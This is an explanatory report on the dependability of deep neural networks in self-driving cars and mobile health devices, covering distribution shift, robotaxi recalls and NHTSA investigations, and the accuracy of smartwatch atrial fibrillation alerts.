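# Deep networks in self-driving cars and mobile health devices: dependability and malicious inputs

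## What happens when a deep network is put inside a car or a health device?

A cyber-physical system uses software to read sensors and act on the physical world, directly or through a person. Examples include self-driving cars and mobile health devices, which are phones, wearables and portable machines that measure, interpret or treat a person's condition outside hospital. Many of these products now rely on deep neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. These networks can fail on inputs unlike their examples, their outputs are hard to explain, and people can deliberately mislead them. Errors that would be minor in a photo album can kill someone when the network is in a car or an insulin pump.

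Lee's *Cyber Physical Systems* (2008) treats feedback as central to these systems. Computers monitor and control a physical process, and the process changes what the computers read next. Lee also points out that timing matters, which people used to ordinary software can easily miss. The system can fail even when a program computes the right answer, if the answer comes after its deadline.

### Two loops

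When a self-driving car approaches a crossing where someone is about to step off the kerb, its cameras, lidar and radar all record the scene. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, describes what each sensor contributes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar captures three-dimensional shape by timing reflected laser pulses. Cameras pick up colour and writing, such as a red light or a street sign. Radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust.

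*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes four software steps that follow sensing. Perception turns the raw measurements into objects, such as a pedestrian with a given position and speed. Prediction estimates where the pedestrian and other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and speed that keep clear of those places, and control converts the plan into braking and steering. The car slows, the sensors record the changed scene, and the cycle starts again.

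An automated insulin system for someone with type 1 diabetes runs the same kind of loop, but more slowly. A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between the cells and sends the reading wirelessly to a controller, whose algorithm adjusts a pump, according to *From algorithm to alarm* (2026). The MiniMed 670G, an early product of this kind, took a reading every five minutes and gave or withheld insulin accordingly, Pharmaceutical Processing World reported, though users still had to request doses for meals. The insulin lowers the glucose, later readings show the fall, and the algorithm responds. Insulin can't be taken back out of the body, whereas a car can release its brakes at once.

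A watch that looks for irregular heartbeats is an advisory device, because it only alerts a person, who then decides what to do. An optical sensor picks up the pulse at the wrist, signal processing removes some of the noise that movement causes, and a network classifies the rhythm. The insulin system is a closed-loop device, because it acts by itself. With an advisory device, the person can catch some wrong outputs, but can also ignore a correct alarm after too many false ones. Cars with a human supervisor fall between the two types. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) predicts that learned driving systems will turn the driver from an operator into a safety supervisor. The software then acts by itself, and the human has perhaps a second or two to intervene.

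Some parts of these loops use classical methods instead of deep networks. The Cambridge insulin system in *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) ran on an Android phone and used model predictive control, in which equations forecast how glucose will respond to each possible dose and the controller picks the dose whose forecast stays closest to the target. Small trials have used networks for dosing. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* describes one with fifteen adults.

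### Learning from examples

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds an adjustable number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function f, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). An input layer receives the pixels or glucose readings, an output layer gives the decision, and hidden layers sit between them. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021) calls a network "deep" if it has two or more hidden layers.

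Training sets the network's weights. In the forward pass, the network computes an output for a training example, such as an image that a person has labelled "pedestrian". A loss function measures how far the output is from the label. In the backward pass, an algorithm works out how each weight contributed to the loss and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over the whole data set many times and use separate validation data to choose between versions of the network. They then test the network on data that played no part in training. According to Shafique and colleagues, developers normally consider the network fit to deploy if its accuracy on the test data exceeds a chosen threshold.

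In this procedure, nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. Conventional braking software might be required to bring pressure to a set value within a certain number of milliseconds of a signal. An engineer can point to the code that meets this requirement, and a tester can check that the tests exercised every branch. Engineers use a network for pedestrians because nobody can write such a requirement at the level of pixels. The data set serves as the specification instead, but it contains only a sample of what a specification would have covered.

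Branch testing is not practical for deep networks either, because the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of units, as Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues point out in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018). If each unit in a single layer of 256 is either on or off, there are 2²⁵⁶ combinations to cover. Testers can instead measure the share of units that their tests switch on at least once, but this measure is not very informative, because one unit's activity usually has only a weak connection with the result.

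In a pilot with six adults, reviewed in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), Pryor and colleagues replaced a conventional insulin controller with a very small network meant to dose in the same way, so they could compare the two directly. Of the network's small automatic doses, 99% were within 0.0317 units of insulin of the original algorithm's, and there were no deviations when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin is most dangerous. This agreement does not prove that the original controller was right, and the same check isn't possible for a pedestrian detector, which has no earlier controller to compare with.

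### Separate modules or one trained system

Engineers can build the car's loop from separate modules or train a network to do most of it at once. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that modular systems give each part a clear objective and let engineers trace failures. The problems arise between modules. Developers may tune perception for detection scores that matter little to planning, and the planner receives the scene as boxes and labels, which omit much of what the sensors recorded. Errors also pass from one module to the next. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision.

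The alternative, end-to-end training, goes back to ALVINN, a road-following system from 1989. Its network took a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a coarse laser range image, passed them through 29 hidden units and output a steering direction. The term has since broadened. Guan and colleagues note that many systems now called end-to-end keep intermediate outputs, such as maps of occupied space, and are called that because developers train the parts jointly for the final driving plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a hybrid. The training signal passes back through the whole model, but the model also produces explicit representations of objects and road layout, and a separate layer checks the trajectories it proposes.

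Companies disagree about how much further to take deep networks in self-driving cars. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai said that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios added that the standards Waymo recommends also suit the firm with the longest record, and that the debate remains open. Tesla scrapped its older code after finding human values very hard to codify, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, which considers the usual contrast between the two firms exaggerated. For dependability, whether a system is called end-to-end probably matters less than whether it produces readable intermediate output, which lets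 an investigator tell whether the software failed to detect a pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and misjudged the situation.

### One missed pedestrian

Engineers had terms for such failures long before deep networks were used in cars. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Since every real system fails sometimes, they add that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Dependability includes several attributes, illustrated here with examples from the two loops.

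| Attribute | Meaning | Self-driving car | Insulin system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | It detects pedestrians throughout the trip | Its doses stay right night after night |
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | It is ready to drive when a passenger calls | It does not drop out whenever the signal weakens |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences | It injures nobody | It causes no severe low blood sugar |
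| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations | Its software is as the maker released it | Its dose limits are as the clinician set them |
| Maintainability | Ability to undergo changes and repairs | Engineers can correct the detector without spoiling it elsewhere | An update can fix the algorithm without upsetting good doses |

These attributes can pull against each other. A car that stops for every shadow may hit nobody, but it is hardly available.

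Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish between failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Suppose that a detector's training images contain almost nobody pushing a handcart at dusk. The resulting weights contain a fault, which can lie dormant through months of ordinary driving. When such a person crosses the road one evening, the fault becomes active and causes an error, in which the network's score for "background" rises above its score for "pedestrian". The detector fails when it passes on a list of objects that omits the person. That list is an external fault for the planner, which works as designed but picks a path through the place where the person is standing.

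When the network misses a pedestrian, the car as a whole has not yet failed. Lidar may detect a solid object there, a checking layer may reject the path, or the person may step back. The network's miss rate therefore describes only one component, and engineers cannot infer a collision rate from it without knowing what happens after a miss. Even for that component, an average error rate is misleading because some errors are more dangerous than others. Cheng and colleagues propose weighting a detector's confusions by severity, with the heaviest penalty for mistaking a pedestrian for background and one of the lightest for mistaking background for a pedestrian. Lee's rule for unreliable parts also applies here. If engineers cannot make a component predictable, the level above it has to compensate.

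Whether a miss counts against the maker also depends on what the maker promised. For a driving system, part of that promise is the operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which the system is designed to work. A health device has a rough counterpart in its intended use, which specifies the patients and conditions it is for. These limits are written in ordinary language, and the training data may not cover everything they include. Cheng and colleagues check coverage by counting pairs of conditions, such as rain with tarmac, because the number of full scenarios grows too quickly as engineers add conditions. Three kinds of weather, three road surfaces and two road shapes make eighteen scenarios and 21 pairs. Two images, one of a sunny, straight stone road and one of a rainy, curved tarmac road, cover six of the pairs, and adding a cloudy, curved mud road brings the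 count to nine. Covering every pair is feasible, but it can still miss a dangerous combination of three conditions, and it doesn't check for handcarts unless someone has listed them.

### Accident and intent

In engineering, safety covers accidents like the one in the handcart story, where nobody meant any harm, while security concerns people who cause trouble on purpose. Shafique and colleagues make the same distinction for networks. They use reliability for changes in the environment or the hardware with no attacker present, and security for an attacker who steals information, ties up the system, alters the network or feeds it a deceptive input.

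Dependability and security overlap. Avižienis and colleagues call a malicious external fault an attack, and hold that any external fault, malicious or not, needs a vulnerability inside the system before it can do damage. Low sun and a deliberately aimed lamp may trigger the same weakness in a camera. Engineers can estimate how often low sun occurs on a route and decide whether the risk is tolerable. But an attacker searches for the worst input, so its rarity in ordinary use is no protection. Security also includes confidentiality, which matters a good deal when the sensor data are a person's heart rhythm or glucose history.

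### A survey from the car industry

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods for making deep networks safer. It names mobile health and autonomous driving as safety-critical uses, and lists the networks' shortcomings as a lack of generalisation, insufficient interpretability and problems with malicious inputs. Houben and colleagues call any feasible method that addresses one or more of these concerns a safety mechanism. They found that most mechanisms address only one, so a complex system will usually need several.

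The survey came out of KI Absicherung, a German project on safe AI for automated driving with funding from the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy. Its contributors worked at research institutes and universities, at carmakers including BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Opel, and at suppliers such as Bosch and Continental. Its methods and examples are therefore mostly about driving. It occasionally covers medicine, such as cases where differences in scanning protocols and anatomy make a network trained on some images fail on others. The survey gives little evidence on whether a method that works on camera images would also work on a single glucose value every five minutes.

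Hardware limits affect both cars and health devices. A car's computer and an insulin pump must respond on time with little memory and power, so developers shrink their networks. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce them on board. The network in Pryor and colleagues' trial needed 11 Kb of storage, compared with about 3,500 Kb for the previous version. Houben and colleagues cite work in which naive compression made networks less robust, and note that researchers had tested the remedies mostly on image classification with small data sets. Developers therefore need to repeat a large network's tests on the smaller version that goes into the device.

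Houben and colleagues wrote that neither the methods in their catalogue nor future extensions of them would be enough to make a system safe, because nobody can fully quantify the real-world settings in which these systems operate. They also asked for practical experience with the methods, and for evidence from that experience to support what engineers call a safety case, a tight argument that the particular system is safe.

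## Why do driving systems fail in situations their training did not cover?

The detector that missed the person with the handcart could have passed every test its developers set, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images and so contained just as few handcarts. If P is the distribution that produced the training and test data, and Q is the distribution of what the car encounters in use, then any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift.

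Let x be an input, y the correct output for it, f the network, and L a loss that runs from 0 (right) to 1 (wrong). The average error under P is

R(P) = Σ p(x, y) · L(f(x), y)

which is the loss on every possible case, weighted by how often P produces that case. R(Q) has the same form, with q in place of p. A test on n independent examples from P estimates R(P) with an uncertainty that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a developer with a large test set can know R(P) very precisely. That precision doesn't carry over to R(Q). Without further assumptions, theory guarantees only that the two averages differ by no more than the total variation distance between P and Q, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. With an error of 1% under P and a distance of 0.1, the error in use could be as high as 11%. Nobody can work out the distance from the training data alone, because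 it depends on Q as well.

Suppose that 0.1% of test scenes are difficult, such as those with handcarts at dusk, and that the detector misses 60% of pedestrians in those scenes and 0.5% in the rest. If every scene has one pedestrian, the average miss rate is about 0.56%, which looks fine. On a market street where difficult scenes make up 5% of the total, the same detector misses about 3.5% of pedestrians, about six times the average rate in the test.

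Developers who know how much more often each kind of scene occurs in use than in testing can correct the estimate by weighting each test result by that ratio, q/p. The correction is weakest for the scenes that matter most. If p is zero, there is no test result to weight, and if p is tiny, one or two results determine most of the estimate.

### Kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. A network trained in sunny Phoenix faces this shift when it drives in a snowy city. A pedestrian in a snowstorm is still a pedestrian, but looks unlike the ones in the training images.

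In label shift, some classes become more or less common, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. A network's scores reflect how common each class was in training, and this affects ambiguous inputs most. Suppose a dim shape at the roadside is ten times likelier to appear when a pedestrian is there than when nobody is. If one spot in 100 holds a pedestrian, Bayes' rule gives a 9% chance that the shape is a person. Outside a stadium after a match, where one spot in five holds a pedestrian, the chance is 71%. A network trained on the first mix would score the shape far too low outside the stadium.

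In concept shift, the correct response to the same input changes. In most of the United States, drivers may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City they may do so only where a sign permits it. The camera image of an empty junction could be identical in both places. More data from the rest of the country would only reinforce the rule that is wrong in New York, so the system needs new labels or a new input, such as a map of local rules.

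A driving system's own steering can also shift its inputs away from its training data. A car that learns by copying humans mostly gets views from the middle of the lane, where humans drive. One small error puts it off-centre, where it has fewer examples to go on and is more likely to make a second error. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that if a copying network errs with probability ε per step on the human's own path, its extra loss over T steps can grow as fast as εT², rather than εT as one might expect. Dean Pomerleau, who built the early road-follower ALVINN, had dealt with the same problem about twenty years earlier by adding training images transformed to look as if the car had strayed.

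### Rare combinations and shortcuts

Many difficult scenes combine ordinary things that rarely occur together. Cones, police officers and heavy rain may each be common enough in the training data, but if each appears independently in one scene in a hundred, all three appear together in one scene in a million.

A large fleet will keep running into situations its developers have never seen, because there are a great many extremely rare combinations of circumstances. If a combination occurs once in ten million miles, a developer who records a million miles has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A fleet that drives 200 million miles, roughly Waymo's total by 2026, should encounter it about twenty times.

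Good coverage doesn't help much if the network learns the wrong thing from it. Geirhos and colleagues described this in 2020 as shortcut learning, in which a network learns a decision rule that works on the usual tests but fails when conditions change. The standard example is a network that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach, because nearly all the cows in its training data stood on grass. A pedestrian detector might likewise rely on zebra crossings and pavements, and so miss somebody walking along a motorway. Testing on more data from the training distribution would not expose this shortcut, because the pedestrians and crossings would keep appearing together.

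### Testing with artificial fog

Researchers have tried to measure part of this problem by deliberately corrupting images. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, which applies fifteen corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and snow, at five strengths to photographs from a standard classification test. Each corrupted photograph keeps its label, so the test isolates covariate shift. Michaelis and colleagues applied the same corruptions to object detection that year, partly on street scenes, and found that standard detectors kept only 30% to 60% of their normal performance.

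Newer tests have mostly replaced these benchmarks for driving. The older ones apply one kind of damage at a time to a still image from one camera, and their simulated fog differs somewhat from real fog. Dong and colleagues (2023) followed them with a benchmark of 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar, including misalignment between the two. Other work uses difficult scenes from real roads instead of artificial damage. In 2025, Waymo released a data set of 4,021 driving segments, about twelve hours of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. Systems are scored by how well their planned paths match those that human raters preferred, which is more relevant to driving than whether they label an image correctly. But the scenes are recordings, so a system's choices cannot change what happens next, and the test misses errors that build up through a car's own steering.

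### Glare, fog and dust on real roads

A federal investigation of Tesla is the closest thing to a corruption benchmark on public roads. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. All four involved Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers and brakes under a human driver's supervision and uses only cameras to sense the road. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the case covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and that this step typically precedes a recall.

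By then the agency had nine crashes on its list, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), its closing summary of the first stage, describes two failures. FSD should detect when glare or airborne dust has degraded the cameras, and then warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

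Tesla began work on an update to the warning function on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla also said publicly in April 2025 that "direct photon counting", a new way of reading the camera sensors, eliminates the degradation from glare. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed this or in which cars. Tesla said that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher than nine.

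In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sun, and how much time passes between the first sign of an obscured view, the alert and the hand-over to the driver. It also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which bears on a dispute over whether to use cameras alone or several types of sensor. Of all the cases on the public record, this one has the best evidence that perception failed on degraded input. However, a human was supposed to be watching in each car, and NHTSA suspects that drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that they had to act. The investigation is still open, and the agency has not found a defect.

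In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai that owners add to ordinary cars, after crashes into stopped vehicles. In crashes like these, the network may have missed the stopped vehicle, the planner may have braked too late, or the driver may have stopped paying attention, and an investigator can't determine which from the impact alone.

### Closed freeway lanes

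Recalls need similar caution. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA, but the report describes what the vehicle did wrong and may include little about which component failed. The remedy for robotaxis is usually a software update, which the company has sometimes installed long before it reports the recall. According to NHTSA, Waymo had repaired all 1,212 cars that might hit gates and chains by the end of its repairs in December 2024, and it reported the recall in May 2025. The fault may also lie outside the network. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), on 672 vehicles, covers the map as well as the driving software.

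It can be hard to assign a cause to a failure, as Waymo's construction-zone recall of June 2026 shows. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (Waymo, 2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed stretches of freeway and drive through them at speed, and lists thirteen events. On two days in April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Under the first explanation, a car may have detected the cones and driven between them anyway. The second is a fault in perception, and it fits the Phoenix events better.

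In response, Waymo improved its cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones higher priority, and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. It also changed its operations to better identify planned closures. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

Waymo cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. Recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

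California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the company must prove its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it can return. Waymo replied that the construction-site incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was working with the state to resume service. The company also suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

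On 19 November Waymo filed one recall for closed lanes and another for police hand signals. Each covers 4,488 vehicles according to the recall documents, Rivers reports, though press reports differ on the numbers. For closed lanes, Waymo had no remedy ready except to keep the cars off freeways. The filing, as quoted by Wilkins, describes the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" such lanes, which again suggests problems in both perception and planning.

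Distribution shift could plausibly cause failures in construction zones, because crews lay out each one differently and the arrangement can change overnight. Construction zones also involve some concept shift, since a lane that was open yesterday is closed today and a row of cones may be the only difference. None of the filings proves that this happened, though. To prove it, an investigator would need the cars' logs, which would show whether the software registered the cones.

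Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) describes a defect in which a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. By that account, the car detected the water but responded wrongly. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. These changes narrowed the operational design domain while engineers worked on the software.

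### Police officers, children and school buses

Waymo's recall for hand signals followed a collision at a junction. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer. The car had evidently recognised the gesture but probably stopped following it once the officer was out of sight, which is a failure of memory and planning more than of recognition. Waymo had finished the update for this on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

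On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica at drop-off time. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to NHTSA, which opened an investigation. The SUV may have hidden the child from the sensors until very late. If so, the relevant decision is the speed the planner chose on a street with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars.

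The longest-running case involves school buses. American drivers must generally stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after media reports that a Waymo had driven around such a bus. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed that December and covering 3,067 vehicles, describes the cause in unusual detail. The cars stopped or slowed for buses but then set off again too early. Waymo had designed them not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no problem until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road.

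According to Waymo, the input to the yielding rule had changed because the component that supplies it had new software, while the network had not failed to see the bus and nothing had changed on the street. The changed input is a kind of distribution shift inside the car, and tests of the yielding rule with the old predictions would not have caught it.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in illegal school bus passings, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of twelve related citations and no collisions. But the incidents continued. The Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, including five in November and one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

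On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and concerns school bus safety violations, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix, and the agency has yet to determine why. The total is withheld from the public filing, and the incidents after the fix are spread over a longer period, so this majority does not show whether the rate rose or fell. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

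Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo tried quick fixes for problems with flooding, school buses and construction zones. Each time, he says, more incidents followed and a recall came later. The freeway incidents of the autumn, which happened after he wrote this, rather strengthen his case. Waymo calls its November recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology, and says that its cars reduce injury-causing crashes compared with human drivers.

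At least one of the Austin incidents involved a cause that the recall did not address. On 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, a Waymo stopped for a school bus that was loading students with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car's software sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account, which is still preliminary. Perception may have been partly to blame, since the software should have been able to identify the bus and its signals without help. But the car had already stopped in the right place, and it moved because the assistant's answer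 was wrong.

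## How reliable are networks in watches, phones and insulin systems?

Health devices face the same kinds of distribution shift as cars, but their errors are harder to notice. Somebody usually notices when a driverless car enters a closed lane, but nobody notices when a watch misses an irregular heartbeat unless the wearer also has a better monitor on. Errors in health devices therefore mostly come to light in studies that give people two devices and compare the results.

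### Irregular heartbeats

Atrial fibrillation (AF) is an irregular heart rhythm that can come and go without symptoms and raises the risk of stroke. Watches check for it by photoplethysmography, shining light into the skin and measuring how much comes back as each pulse of blood passes. Software calculates the time between beats, which AF makes erratic.

Smartwatches can flag possible atrial fibrillation without a deep network. Apple's early alert measured how much the intervals between heartbeats varied, then applied a counting rule. *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches* reports that Apple required at least five out of six consecutive one-minute recordings to be irregular within 48 hours, while Fitbit required at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm. The large studies of these alerts are therefore evidence about optical sensors and alert rules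 more than about deep networks.

The Apple Heart Study, summarized in *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*, enrolled 419,297 watch owners who had not reported atrial fibrillation (AF) before. Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 people (0.52%) received an alert. Researchers mailed them a patch that records an electrocardiogram (ECG), the heart's electrical signal, for up to a week. Of the 450 who returned patches with usable data, 34% had AF. The other alerts may still have been correct, because people wore the patch about two weeks later and AF is intermittent, as Stanford Medicine (2019) pointed out. When the watch and patch recorded at the same time, 84% of alerts coincided with AF.

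The 84% comes from people the watch had already flagged once, so AF was far more common among them than among ordinary users. About four in five of those who got an alert supplied no usable patch data. People without an alert got no patch, so the study couldn't count the cases the watch missed.

The Fitbit Heart Study had a similar design and 455,699 participants, about 1% of whom received an alert. *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation* reports that 98.2% of alerts were correct when an ECG patch was recording at the same time. But of 340 patch wearers with AF, the Fitbit flagged 230 during the patch week and missed 110, according to the counts in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Technologies for the Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation*, which gives a sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom a test flags) of 68%. These people had all set off an alert before, so their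 episodes were probably longer than average, and the sensitivity for the general public may well be lower. The typical participant was in their forties, whereas AF mostly affects older people.

*Wearables and Atrial Fibrillation* describes a study that tested a deep network for detecting atrial fibrillation (AF) on Apple Watch data in two settings. In hospital patients about to have their heart rhythm reset, sensitivity was 98% and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom a test correctly clears) was 90.2%. Among outpatients, sensitivity fell to 67.7% and specificity to 67.6%. Some of this drop is probably a generalisation gap, since the hospital patients were lying still and in a sustained arrhythmia. Some may come from the labels, because the outpatients reported their own AF, and someone with intermittent AF can have a regular pulse on the day of the recording.

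### How many alerts are right?

Even a test that generalises perfectly can produce mostly false alerts if the condition is rare. If p is the share of users who have the condition, the share of alerts that are right is

sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Take a watch with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and 100,000 users.

| | 2% have the condition | 0.2% have the condition |
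|---|---|---|
| Users with the condition | 2,000 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 1,900 | 190 |
| False alerts | 980 | 998 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 66% | 16% |

The watch is equally good in both columns, but the share of its alerts that are right depends on how common AF is, so results from clinics can mislead. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Apple Watch Electrocardiogram for Atrial Fibrillation* pooled eleven studies, and 47% of their participants had AF. At that rate, nearly 99% of the alerts from the watch in the table would be right.

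Repeated testing increases the number of false alerts. If each reading has 99% specificity and the errors are independent, a healthy person who takes one reading a day for 90 days has a 60% chance of at least one false alert. Something similar may have happened in the Omron Heart Study, which gave home ECG monitors to people in Japan with high blood pressure. Over three months, 1,700 of the 3,820 people analysed had at least one "possible AF" notification, but physicians confirmed AF in only 220, according to *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts*.

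Human review can filter these alerts before they do harm. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, EQUAL, of 437 Dutch patients aged 65 or over at raised risk of stroke. After six months, doctors had found new AF in 9.6% of those with a watch and 2.3% of those with standard care. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that the watch labelled at least one ECG as AF in 37 patients, only 20 of whom turned out to have it. Two nurses checked the recordings within 24 hours and took suspicious ones to a cardiologist, so the other 17 patients did not go straight from a false label to treatment. The trial tested the watch together with this review, so its result may not hold for someone who buys a watch but has nobody to read the ECGs.

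All the EQUAL patients with confirmed AF began taking anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding. It is still uncertain whether the benefit outweighs this risk for short episodes that only a watch would find, and EQUAL was too small to measure strokes. Tobias Uhe, a cardiologist in Leipzig, said in November 2026 that no data yet show that more intensive rhythm monitoring reduces repeat strokes. False alerts can also cause harm. USC's *An Apple (Watch) a Day* cites a 2020 case in which a patient made repeated, needless emergency visits after AF notifications. The balance of benefit and risk looks better for people who have been treated for AF and are fairly likely to have a recurrence. In a randomised trial of patients whose doctors had destroyed the heart tissue that triggers AF, those with a watch had less than half the rate of unplanned hospital stays, according to the American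 College of Cardiology's *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (2026).

### Movement, gaps and skin tone

Movement shifts a wearable's optical sensor against the skin and changes the light signal. In *Investigating Sources of Inaccuracy in Wearable Optical Heart Rate Sensors* (2020), Bent and colleagues tested six wearables on 53 people and found that heart-rate errors averaged 30% higher during activity than at rest. Makers often deal with this by discarding data recorded during movement, which leaves gaps in the record.

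Gaps in the data can completely hide a short episode of atrial fibrillation (AF). *Wearable smartwatches for atrial fibrillation detection and burden estimation after ablation* simulates a version of Apple's schedule in which the watch checks for one minute every two hours, then every 15 minutes once it finds AF. A half-hour episode has about a one in four chance of coinciding with a two-hourly check, and it would end before enough further checks had found an irregular rhythm. A better network couldn't fix this, because it would never receive the missing data.

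Detection also depended on time in a trial of stroke patients with implanted monitors. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) reports that longer episodes of atrial fibrillation (AF) were easier to detect, and that patients who charged their device less often wore it longer and had more of their AF detected. The trial found no significant difference between an Apple Watch Series 10 and a PulseOn device.

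Other comparisons did find differences between devices. The BASEL study tested the ECG functions of five devices on 211 patients, and *From Wristbands to Implants* lists sensitivities from 58% for the Withings ScanWatch to 85% for the Apple Watch 6 and Samsung Galaxy Watch3. Apple had reported 98.5% in its own validation. Much of the difference comes from scoring, because the BASEL researchers counted an inconclusive tracing as a failure. When the devices did classify a tracing, each was right at least 92% of the time, but an inconclusive result still leaves a patient at home without an answer.

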